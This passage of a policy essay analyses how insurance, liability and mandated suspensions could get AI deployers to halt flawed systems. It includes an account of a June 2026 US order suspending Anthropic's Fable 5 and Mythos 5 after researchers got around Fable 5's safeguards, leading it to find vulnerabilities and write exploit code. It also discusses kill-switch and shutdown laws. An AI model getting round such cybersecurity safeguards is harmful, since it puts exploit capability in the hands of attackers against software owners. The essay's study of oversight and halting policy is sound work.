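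Insurers work hardest to prevent losses when they have a few large customers and could face huge claims. With many small policies, inspecting each customer costs too much, and the insurer can wait to learn from claims which risks are serious. The article finds the same pattern in pollution insurance, which seems to reduce catastrophic accidents such as oil spills but has a weak or even harmful effect on frequent small ones. Specialist insurers also tend to do better, especially mutuals, which their customers own.

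Unclear liability can lead insurers to prevent lawsuits instead of accidents. The article cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who buried damaging information. Negligence law creates a related problem when courts judge care by industry practice. An insurer that covered all ten deployers might prefer that none halted, since one halt could make the other nine look careless. Trout therefore favours clearer and stricter liability.

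### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

American nuclear power is the article's strongest example. Early on, utilities couldn't get affordable insurance and were reluctant to build reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry liability insurance and provided government support for losses beyond it. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier.

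That pool did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Since 1975, the law had also required operators to share the cost of very large accidents at one another's plants, much as Friedman proposes for AI companies. But they would pay only after an accident, and the arrangement hadn't led them to police one another.

After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant operators realised that one carelessly run plant could ruin them all. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. They also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). An operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and a poor inspection raises its premium and lowers its standing among its peers. INPO once forced out a plant owner's top executives by passing damaging information to the federal regulator, which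 can revoke licences.

Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, though nobody can observe how safe the plants would have been without it. There is better evidence that nuclear insurers judged the risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, while a government report had estimated one every 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

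Like the nuclear operators, the leading AI developers are few and share a reputation. But in 1979 most nuclear operators were regional utilities that didn't compete for customers, so they had less to lose by sharing information. Reactors also change slowly, while AI systems can change enough within months to make an inspection out of date. This arrangement fits deployers less well, because thousands of companies can't inspect one another closely. But if a developer runs its model on its own servers, a mutual insurer could require the developer to cut off all customers' access to a dangerous model.

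### The case for compulsory insurance

Trout doubts that AI companies would form such a mutual without pressure, because the overconfident firms that most need insurance are the least likely to buy it, and each developer benefits from the others' precautions whether or not it joins. He proposes a law that would require only the most advanced developers to each carry about $2bn or more of insurance against named catastrophes. The law would also bar them from insuring through their own subsidiaries, which have little reason to challenge their parent companies.

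Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of that amount a year. He expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2bn. Governments would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten that if they didn't, insurers would be made to provide the cover jointly at a higher price.

He expects much less from a law requiring many developers and deployers to buy about $100m of general cover. Insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and spend little on inspecting each customer. In the ten-deployer example, an insurer with a $100m limit would save at most $1m a month in expected claims when a firm halted. It could demand a halt as a condition of cover, but it wouldn't pay the firm the $1.5m it needed to halt willingly.

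### AI exclusions and new agent policies

Many older business policies neither include nor exclude harm done by AI. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so insurers may be covering AI risks they never priced. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that insurers have begun to exclude these risks. Over 90% of business leaders in one survey wanted insurance designed for advanced AI.

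Specialists such as Armilla and Testudo, and established insurers such as Munich Re, have started to sell insurance against AI failures. When Trout reviewed these products in 2025, they covered small and medium-sized failures, such as a chatbot's costly mistake. Trout and colleagues think cover worth billions of dollars per company is possible by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on safety standards.

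Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that an insurer can price coverage for an agent only if the agent has a defined job and limited permissions. In their test on 1,000 records of coding agents at work, accurate premiums alone only moved the losses to the insurer, while intervening before risky actions reduced the average estimated loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

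A shared flaw is much harder to insure than separate mistakes. Xu and colleagues show that adding customers doesn't remove the risk of a failure that hits them all at once. Suppose claims average $1,000 per customer in most years, but one year in a hundred a flaw in the shared model costs every customer $100,000. A fair premium is about $2,000, so in the bad year the insurer owes fifty times what it collected, whether it has a thousand customers or a million.

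More than 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues. They recommend that insurers exclude shared risks that are currently uninsurable, such as failures at model providers. If insurers did this, even a policy written for AI agents might not cover the flaw that the ten firms share.

Insurers already limit cover for similar disasters in ordinary computing. Beazley's *Addressing catastrophic cyber risk* warns that some possible losses would exceed what private markets could withstand. Beazley halves the cover for smaller customers' own losses if a major cloud provider is down for more than 72 hours. Trout estimates that any one company can insure at most about $20bn privately.

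Insurers can cope with some catastrophes that they know about and can limit, such as nuclear accidents, but they do much worse with dangers they haven't imagined. Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers commonly included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. Afterwards they excluded it or raised prices sharply, and at Chicago's O'Hare airport the price per dollar of coverage rose more than 275-fold. Trout and colleagues expect the most extreme AI risks to need a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, government support, or catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens.

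Until such cover exists, deployers whose insurance excludes shared flaws must pay the damages themselves, which gives those that can afford them a stronger reason to halt.

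## Mandated suspension

Liability, insurance and repayment are all meant to give deployers a reason to halt. A mandated suspension, which is an order or legal duty to halt, removes the choice. It can apply to one firm or to every firm whose system has the flaw, but it achieves much less when it applies to only one.

### One firm or all of them

Suppose a government orders one of the ten deployers to switch off its agent, and 80% of its users move to the other nine. As with a voluntary halt, this prevents $3m of expected harm a month instead of $15m. The other nine firms share an extra $1.6m of profit and have no more reason to halt than before. If a single running system is enough to cause a disaster, the order does not reduce the risk.

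An order that binds all ten firms leaves users with no flawed agent to move to. A large enough penalty also removes the gain from continuing. With 80% replacement, a firm that kept its agent on while the other nine obeyed would gain $12.3m a month, so the penalty has to be higher than that. The order gives the firms the same result as a binding agreement, without a deal that might break competition law.

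### When a general order is worth its cost

Switching off all ten agents costs $20m a month in profit and prevents $150m of expected harm if the flaw is real. Ordering all ten to be suspended is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a real flaw is above about 13% (20/150). A single firm that counts everyone's losses equally would have the same threshold.

Suspension also deprives users of the agents. If each agent is worth u million dollars a month to its users, beyond what they pay for it, the threshold becomes (20 + 10u)/150.

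| Users' monthly loss per agent | Total monthly cost of the order | Flaw must be at least this likely |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20m | 13% |
| $1m | $30m | 20% |
| $5m | $70m | 47% |
| $10m | $120m | 80% |
| $13m | $150m | 100% |

A suspension order should cover only the AI systems that have the flaw, because users lose less if they can switch to an agent without it.

A milder order may prevent most of the harm. Suppose disabling web browsing removes 90% of the harm and costs the firms 30% of their profit. That step costs $6m and prevents $135m of harm if the flaw is real, so it is worthwhile if the flaw is more than about 4% likely. Switching off the rest of the agent costs another $14m and prevents only another $15m of harm, so it is worthwhile only if the flaw is more than about 93% likely.

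Only $50m of the $150m falls on the firms, so they would favour a general order only if they thought the flaw at least 40% likely, whereas the public should favour one from 13%. Between those two probabilities, all ten firms could oppose a worthwhile order without disputing the evidence.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best-known order to halt an AI system applied to one company. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

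Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report, and at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script to see when access would end and lost Fable 5 at 9:59pm, more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

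Stan (2026) wrote in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Washington had apparently never forced a commercial AI product offline before this order. The use of export controls was also unusual, because those on AI had previously applied to shipments of chips or transfers of model weights. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that foreigners' remote access to American software had not generally counted as an export. Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop* that the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis.

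Anthropic complied but objected that the order would do little good. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could reproduce the demonstrated exploit for one of them. Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

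These tests came from the company with the most to gain from a reversal. The government may also have worried less about those particular vulnerabilities than about what people could do with the model if they found a better bypass. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. But the government disclosed no specific finding, so outsiders can't judge whether it had stronger evidence.

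Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and the government's testers examined it. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and quick warnings about serious bypasses.

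### Where Fable 5's users went

The suspension gave researchers a rare chance to measure how much users replace a halted model with another. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Anthropic's coding tool can add a line to a developer's work naming the model that helped. In those three days, 82% of the code submissions Hua tracked named Fable 5. During the suspension, fewer than 1% did, and 75% named Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model that stayed available.

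The developers didn't slow down during the suspension, averaging 5.0 submissions a day compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's release. With Fable 5 available, the share of submissions that projects accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, which could be due to chance. After the model came back, only 27% of the tracked submissions named it, though Anthropic was limiting its use for part of that time.

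Hua's data can't show how many developers left for a rival, because they identify only Claude models. Figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, give a rough idea. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), from an independent blog, puts Anthropic's share of weekly traffic at 19.1% before the release, 20.7% in release week and 17.6% by the end of June. OpenAI's share rose from 2.9% to 4.5% after release week, and the GLM models of the Chinese company Z.ai reached 6.7%. But Z.ai would probably have gained users anyway, because it released a much cheaper coding model in the same week that the suspension began to have an effect.

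Most of the replacement use therefore seems to have gone to other Anthropic models. If the company's tests were right, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so users who switched to it kept the ability that had apparently alarmed the government. The order would then have removed very little of that danger.

The suspension also did less harm to users and Anthropic than most halts would, because developers had a close substitute and had built little on Fable 5 after only three days of use. *When the Model Retires* (2026) points out that when a company retires an established model, every request to it fails from the shutdown date. Anthropic gave customers between 60 and 114 days' notice before retiring its older Claude 3 models, whereas an emergency order against a model of that age would give them hours.

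### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez examined a much larger set of cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models from rival companies, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents using definitions Perez had fixed beforehand. Perez resolved their disagreements by a set procedure and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80%), nobody stopped the system.

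Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as a company withdrawing its product. Government agencies ordered 58 and courts 41. Platforms or cloud companies cut off 34 systems, and automatic cut-offs inside the system caused the other 32.

Perez also asked what had been missing when nobody stopped the system. In 340 cases, someone could have stopped it and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had both the technical means and the legal authority. Perez classed 506 of these as lacking authority and 126 as lacking technology. For agents and other autonomous systems, however, 30 of 35 lacked technology.

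The 80% figure doesn't measure free-riding, or even how often a halt would have been right. Some harms, such as a car crash, are over before anyone can intervene, and Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after a completed harm as a stop. The database also misses many accidents that somebody quietly prevented. The two models agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped a system but only 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Under Perez's rules, deepfakes and similar content also counted as a legal gap, which accounts for part of the 506.

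The 340 cases in which someone could have acted most resemble the ten deployers' situation. Free-riding could explain some of them, but so could honest doubt or a failure to notice the harm, and the study didn't record motives.

### Who can order a halt today

Perez found binding stopping requirements in only seven of forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. The seven are the EU AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, two measures from China, two from South Korea and one from Vietnam. Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a system in operation.

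The main duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must build in a way to interrupt the system safely, and may have to disable or recall a system that breaks the rules. Deployers must suspend use if they have reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, and must tell the provider and the authorities. The decision to suspend therefore depends on the judgement of the deployer, which profits from continued use.

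These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

National regulators can require companies to correct or recall a dangerous high-risk system. According to Perez, their power over systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous begins on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. When a shared model has a flaw, the Commission's power is the closest thing to a general order to halt, because one demand to the developer could stop every deployer that depends on its servers.

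In the United States, no federal law on AI gives an official the power to halt a running system. An executive order from June 2026 sets up voluntary testing and expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same from January 2027, but neither lets the state halt a model. Industry regulators can still act within their own fields, as California's DMV did with robotaxis.

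The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026, would fill part of this gap. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off access, block a dangerous pattern of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after a serious incident. Congress has not passed the bill. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a similar shutdown capability. The PAUSE Act, a 2026 California bill, also failed. It would have paused a companion chatbot after repeated signs that its user was in crisis, but only for that user and only until a person had reviewed the conversation.

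The table applies these powers to the ten firms, whose flaw is public but has harmed nobody yet.

| Power or duty | When it applies | Would it halt the ten agents now? |
|---|---|---|
| EU deployers' duty to suspend | The deployer has reason to see a risk in a high-risk system | No, because the duty hasn't started |
| EU regulators' powers | A high-risk system is dangerous | Only if the agents count as high-risk |
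| European Commission's power over general-purpose models | The Commission decides to require a measure | Possibly, through the developer |
| US export controls | Foreigners have access to a controlled model | Only if the developer then cuts off everyone |
| South Korea's emergency shutdown | People's lives or bodies are in imminent danger | Probably not, since the flaw threatens files and money |
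| Proposed AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident has occurred | No |

A law that requires suspension only after an accident repeats the pattern Oster found among parents, who vaccinated more after an outbreak. In the example, waiting for the first accident means accepting an expected loss of $1,500m.

### Mistaken orders and political misuse

A general order based on a false alarm stops ten useful services at once. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts called for a reversal within three days of the June directive. Their protest shows how quickly experts can dispute an order, though it doesn't prove that this one was wrong.

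A government could promise to repay the firms' lost profit if the flaw turned out to be harmless. If it thought there was a 50% chance of that, it would expect to pay $10m for a one-month suspension that prevented $75m of expected harm. The promise would give officials a reason to check their evidence and firms less reason to fight the order. It could also make an agency too reluctant to order suspensions if the money came out of its own budget.

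Political misuse is easier when an order names one company. An official who wanted to help a favoured firm could suspend its rival, whose customers would then switch to the favoured firm. Requiring every order to name the flaw and cover every system known to have it would make this harder, because the favoured firm would have to stop too if its system had the flaw. If this rule had applied in June, the government would have had to either suspend the other models that could find the same vulnerabilities or explain why Fable 5 was different.

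Such a rule wouldn't prevent informal pressure. Perez reports that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, under protest, although nothing obliged it to. A company can at least challenge a formal order in court.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Good evidence about a new flaw may take weeks to gather. In the ten-deployer example, each week of waiting costs an expected $35m if the flaw is real, while each week of an unnecessary halt costs under $5m in profit. This favours ordering a short halt first and reviewing it quickly. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but would have to obey in the meantime. EU regulators can give a company up to 15 working days to correct a system that breaks the rules. If the flaw is real, running the ten agents for those three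 weeks would do an expected $105m of harm.

The developer holds much of the evidence and has an interest in keeping its model on sale. Perez suggests giving deployers' evidence more weight. At present, a deployer that sees a serious incident in a high-risk system must tell the provider first and the authorities afterwards. Perez would require the deployer to tell both at once, and the authorities to respond to credible evidence by a deadline.

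Orders that suspend all deployers could also make firms more willing to report flaws. A firm that halts alone loses money, but one whose report leads all ten to halt is $3m a month better off. If regulators suspended only the firm that reported the flaw, it would do better to keep quiet.

### Systems beyond an order's reach

An order binds only the firms that a government can punish. Suppose two of the ten deployers are abroad and ignore it, and 80% of the other eight firms' users move to them. If the flaw is real, the monthly chance of an accident then falls only from 10% to 8.4%, so the order prevents $24m of expected harm instead of the $150m it would prevent if all ten firms halted. It costs the eight firms $16m. A government that ignored the foreign firms' extra profit would therefore need to think the flaw at least 67% likely before giving the order. If one running system is enough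 to cause a disaster, the order prevents no harm.

Downloaded models present a similar problem because their developers can't switch them off. A government can still enforce a suspension order against a business that runs one, whoever built the model, because the business has offices, customers and a bank account. Criminals and hobbyists are much harder to reach.

Perez proposes emergency powers over the companies that supply computing power, host models or carry an agent's requests to other services. None of the laws Perez examined covers the servers, chips or power supply that agents depend on. Some researchers would go further and build chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their authorisation. That would make halting the default, but whoever controlled the renewals would hold enormous power.

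International cooperation can cover some of the remaining gap. When the Conficker computer worm spread in 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers volunteered to work together to contain it. A participant later recalled that the group couldn't force anyone to do anything because the members would have left. A government can therefore expect help against a worm that threatens everyone, but less help in halting a product that earns foreign firms money.

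### Rules for restarting

None of the laws Perez examined fully explains when a suspended system may return. In June, Anthropic and the government worked out the steps as they went. The company repaired the reported weakness, government testers checked the repair, and access returned in stages. An order could set out such steps from the start, as CISA's order on Ivanti products did.

The test for restarting can be the same as the test for halting. Suppose the government is certain that the flaw is real, and the developer produces a repair with an 80% chance of working. The chance that the flaw remains is 20%, above the 13% threshold, so the agents should stay off until further tests give more confidence in the repair. If users are losing $5m a month for each agent, the threshold is 47%, and the agents should restart immediately.

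Perez recommends that every emergency order state its reasons, name the conditions for restarting and who may certify them, and expire after a short period unless the government shows that it is still necessary. Expiry protects firms from an order that officials forget or prefer not to lift. However, an order could expire before the flaw is fixed. The government can reduce that risk by renewing the order whenever the repair has not passed its tests.

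Regulators must also decide whether all ten firms restart together. If each firm may restart as soon as it has a tested repair, the fastest wins customers from the others, which rewards quick repairs. This switching does no harm, because the customers are moving to a safer system. But the chance to win customers also gives every firm a reason to exaggerate how well its repair works, so someone outside the firm should test it.
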